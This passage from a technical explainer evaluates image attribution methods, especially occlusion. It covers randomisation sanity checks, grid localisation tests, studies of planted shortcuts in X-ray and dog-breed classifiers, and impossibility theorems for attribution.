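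Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network labels new images no better than chance. Even so, guided backpropagation gave positive values to most of a handwritten zero, and the digit's shape also remained visible with Integrated Gradients. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps.

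The digit stays visible because gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative. If the background is black and black has the value 0, every background pixel gets 0 whatever the network has learned. Only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero value, so the map has the shape of the digit with either set of weights.

The test also needs careful interpretation, because two maps may look alike when their correct answers are alike. If a map measures the effect of turning each pixel black, the correct value for a pixel that is already black is 0 in any network. A photograph with several objects, only one of which matters to the trained network, would give a clearer result.

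Another difficulty with randomising from the top down is that a faithful map of the partly random network could resemble the original. After the first few stages, the lower layers still have their trained weights and may respond more strongly to a bird than to the sky. The random layers above combine these responses arbitrarily, but altering the bird may still change the output more than altering the sky. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that other researchers have discussed important shortcomings of top-down randomisation, and uses the test only as a complementary check.

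That paper nevertheless reports a serious problem with SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. After the researchers randomised the last three layers of VGG16, which turn features into class scores, the new SplitLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. A method so insensitive to these layers can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

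*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version of the test by Hedström and colleagues that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass easily.

### Would occlusion pass?

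The 2018 study tested only methods that use gradients. Occlusion depends on the network only through its outputs, so a different network should usually give a different map. But some of the image's structure could remain, because a region that already resembles the fill tends to get a low attribution in any network. For a linear model, covering one pixel at a time with zero gives exactly the same map as gradient times input, so occlusion might show the same pattern, in which the shape remains and the signs change.

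Two recent studies of other perturbation methods found that explanations changed greatly when the network's weights were randomised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used 100 ImageNet photographs to test a method that computes a soft mask for each image. The masks for the trained and fully random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4.2 per cent of their combined area. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used 1,000 random masks to explain how a network compares two inputs. Its maps lost their structure as soon as the researchers randomised one layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom of the network.

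Klotz and colleagues' satellite study included occlusion, which scored only slightly better than a random map. But their variant of the test measures complexity rather than similarity, so the low score does not mean that occlusion is insensitive to the model's weights.

### Image grids

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, joined four photographs into a 2-by-2 grid and made a map for the class of one photograph. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. Their localisation score is

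positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

If a map assigns 6 units of attribution to the correct cell and 2, 1 and 1 to the other three cells, the score is 0.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a map with all its attribution in the correct cell scores 1.

In the simplest version, the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid at once, so the right answer is not quite certain. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other, and a faithful map would then highlight both cells.

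Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty with DiFull, a version that passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. Pixels in the other three cells cannot affect the score, so their correct attribution is zero. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Another version, DiPart, allows some influence across the borders and gave similar results. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced the design, and the later paper extended it to deeper networks.

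Grad-CAM clearly failed the DiFull test because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. With an ordinary photograph of two dogs, nobody could be sure that highlighting both was an error.

### Occlusion by layer and patch size

Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps with each method in each version of the test. They also applied every method at several depths in the network. At a deeper layer, occlusion covers a square of the activation grid instead of the image, so it explains only the layers after that one.

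| Layer | Square's width | Stride | Occlusion in the Grid Pointing Game | Occlusion in DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 16 pixels | 8 | Good on about half the maps, noisy on the rest | Nearly perfect |
| Middle layer | 5 cells | 2 | Better | Slightly lower |
| Last convolutional layer | 5 cells | 2 | Best | Slightly lower |

The small decline in DiFull comes from squares that lie across the border between two photographs. Such a square hides part of the correct photograph, so the score falls, and the method credits the whole square. On the image, where each photograph is 224 pixels wide, this error reaches up to 8 pixels into the next photograph, or 4 per cent of its width. At the last convolutional layer of VGG19, each photograph is only 14 cells wide and the error can reach 3 cells, or 21 per cent. These figures assume that the first square starts at the edge.

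The study used one square size at each layer, so it does not show how patch size alone affects the result. At the image level the squares were small, each covering about 0.5 per cent of one photograph. Larger squares might have done better in the Grid Pointing Game by hiding more evidence at once, but they would also have spread more attribution across the borders between photographs. A map made with the 16-pixel square takes 3,025 runs of the model on a grid 448 pixels wide.

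The design of DiFull partly guarantees occlusion's nearly perfect score, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output, whatever the colour of the square. The test therefore does not address the main objection to occlusion, that the network may respond to the fill. If a black square over the correct photograph distorts the network's output, the attribution is still in the correct cell and counts as a success. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be used to evaluate attributions within the correct cell, and call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

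RISE did poorly in every version and at every layer. Rao and colleagues blame the random masks, because a pixel in the wrong cell gets the same credit as a pixel in the correct cell whenever both are visible. The scoring may add to the problem, because RISE gives positive values even to irrelevant pixels. Suppose every pixel in the correct cell gets 0.9 and every pixel in the other three cells gets 0.7. The correct cell ranks first, but the map's localisation score is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.7), or 0.30. Subtracting 0.7 from every pixel's value before scoring would raise the score to 1.

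Comparing methods at the same depth also removed much of the difference between them. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM, which people normally apply only there. In studies that compare Grad-CAM with occlusion on pixels, such as the one by Klotz and colleagues, part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from explaining fewer layers.

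Layer-wise relevance propagation had the best scores, but Rao and colleagues made one version of it fail completely by adding a layer to the network. Two units in this layer collected the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancelled in the next layer, so the network's outputs stayed the same. That version counted only the positive contributions, so it moved nearly all the attribution to photographs that could not affect the score. Occlusion on the image cannot fail this way, because two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same occlusion map.

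### Planting a shortcut

A grid test shows whether a map highlights the right photograph, but developers more often worry about a cue inside the photograph. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. In the bone-age task, for instance, every X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class carried the tag.

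Before making any maps, they checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the shortcut and counted how often the label changed to that class. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if the label changed more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it changed less than 10 per cent of the time. This check is also a perturbation test, like pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari.

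Adebayo and colleagues then tested four gradient-based attribution methods. The table gives the visual similarity between pairs of maps in the bone-age task. The "ideal map" highlights only the shortcut. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak.

| Maps compared | Desired result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
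|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, on images without the tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut network on blurred images, and the ideal map | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was present and the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for the normal network. In the dog task, gradient maps for the normal network were closer to the ideal map than those for the shortcut network (0.76 versus 0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that the network relied on it.

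Some of these false alarms may be less serious than they look. Adebayo and colleagues called a network normal if adding the tag rarely changed the label it predicted, but the tag could still have changed the class score. The similarity measure may also overstate the match, because a mostly dark map agrees with a mostly dark ideal map over much of the image.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The third row of the table covers the case of a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the shortcut did make some difference. That difference would be hard to use because a developer normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random starts would also give somewhat different maps, and nothing in either map would point to a missing tag.

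Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a score intended to compare all types of explanation. According to its subtitle, however, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts.

Blur was harder to detect even when it was present. It covers the background, so its position changes from one image to the next. It is also a property of an area rather than an object in it, so even a map that correctly highlighted the background would not show whether the network was responding to the background's blur, colour or contents.

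Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
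|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on something the user defines with example images, such as a tag. Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the shortcut network. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median answer by a point with or without a warning, so they may have made people slightly more doubtful of the network, but not enough to reject it.

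Some of these conclusions apply logically to occlusion, although none of the results measured it. Covering parts of an X-ray without a tag cannot reveal what a tag would do. If the tag is present and the network relies on it, covering it should lower the score, unless another cue is enough to keep the score up. Petsiuk and colleagues' maps of the fire hydrants showed the planted dots in this way, but the researchers knew what they had planted.

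Occlusion would probably work poorly with blur as well. Covering part of a blurred background leaves the rest visible, so the score may hardly fall. Using blur as the fill would be worse, because each blurred patch could add the cue that the network had learned. On a sharp photograph, the score for the chosen class might rise wherever the patch covered the background, and that background would then appear in the map as evidence against the class.

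### Completeness and linearity

The planted-shortcut study found that some maps failed on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved a more general limit. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's score on the input minus its average score on a set of reference inputs. The set may contain just one input, such as a black image.
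- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires some reference values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and a family of models flexible enough to include simple bent lines. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

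Suppose a model's score depends only on the brightness of one region, which is 0.6 in the photograph. The user wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if the region became slightly brighter. The reference input is black (brightness 0). Because no other feature affects the score, completeness and linearity require the region's attribution to be the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Attribution |
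|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Models A and B both get an attribution of zero, but a small increase in the region's brightness raises the score in A and lowers it in B. An attribution of zero therefore does not mean that the region has no effect. Models A and C behave identically at brightness values between 0.5 and 0.7, but they get different attributions because they differ at a brightness of 0.

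Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour a user might want to tell apart. A user who must decide from the attributions alone whether a model is rising or falling has a lowest chance of being right across all rising models and another across all falling ones. These two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The user can still be right about particular models, but cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

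### Typical models

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases, because a worst-case theorem could be harmless if the models behind it never arise in practice. They proved that, for simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time under their stated conditions. A user who took a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the score would be wrong that often.

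They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image datasets. For 20 examples per network, they changed individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded the true effect on the output. They tried to predict from the attributions whether raising the feature would help and whether the output was sensitive to it. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

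The image result is limited evidence about occlusion maps because the study did not test occlusion or RISE. The features were single pixels, while users of occlusion usually ask about a region large enough to contain part of an object. The study's version of LIME also made small random changes to pixels instead of covering superpixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features tend to occur together and equally good models disagree about which of them matters more, no ranking can be faithful and stable and also put every feature in order. If one trained copy of a network uses a dog's ears and another uses its muzzle, a single ranking cannot be right for both. Averaging over many copies gives a stable result but no longer orders the related features. This limit also applies to perturbation methods, but only when one ranking has to cover several models, so an occlusion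 map can still describe one particular network.

### What the theorem leaves open for occlusion

Single-patch occlusion is not complete, as seen with the two-cue models, so the main theorem does not formally cover it. It still has the same limitation for models A, B and C, which each depend on only one region. For such models, the occlusion formula with a black fill gives the same attributions of 0, 0 and 0.4. Occlusion cannot tell A from B because it measures the score only at the original and the fill, and not at any point between them.

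Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a result by Han and colleagues that every perturbation-based method has some neighbourhood where its attributions do not match the model. Any method that summarises a complicated function in a few numbers loses some information about it.

Occlusion measures exactly how much the score changes when a particular fill replaces a particular patch. SHAP values don't always reveal this change, since they are the same for the "either" and "both" models. A user who wants to know the effect of slightly brightening the region has to test that change in another run.

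### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same general approach of defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For very small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger ones, the user can sample many altered inputs and check whether the output changes. If a feature affects the score over 40 per cent of the range being tested, there is about an 8 per cent chance that five random samples will all miss the effect.

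Guarantees require many more model runs when several features can interact. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, the user asks whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Roughly 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. If the output can change ten times as fast, the effect could be confined to a much smaller share of the possible pixel combinations, and the test could need an impractical number of runs.

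Testing whether one particular cue affects a model takes much less work. To find out whether a hospital tag changes a diagnosis, a developer can paste the tag onto 100 X-rays that lack it and count the changed labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they checked their networks. If no labels change and the X-rays are a random sample, the true rate is probably below about 3 per cent. This test doesn't detect the effect of stripes, blur or any other cue that the developer has not thought to add.
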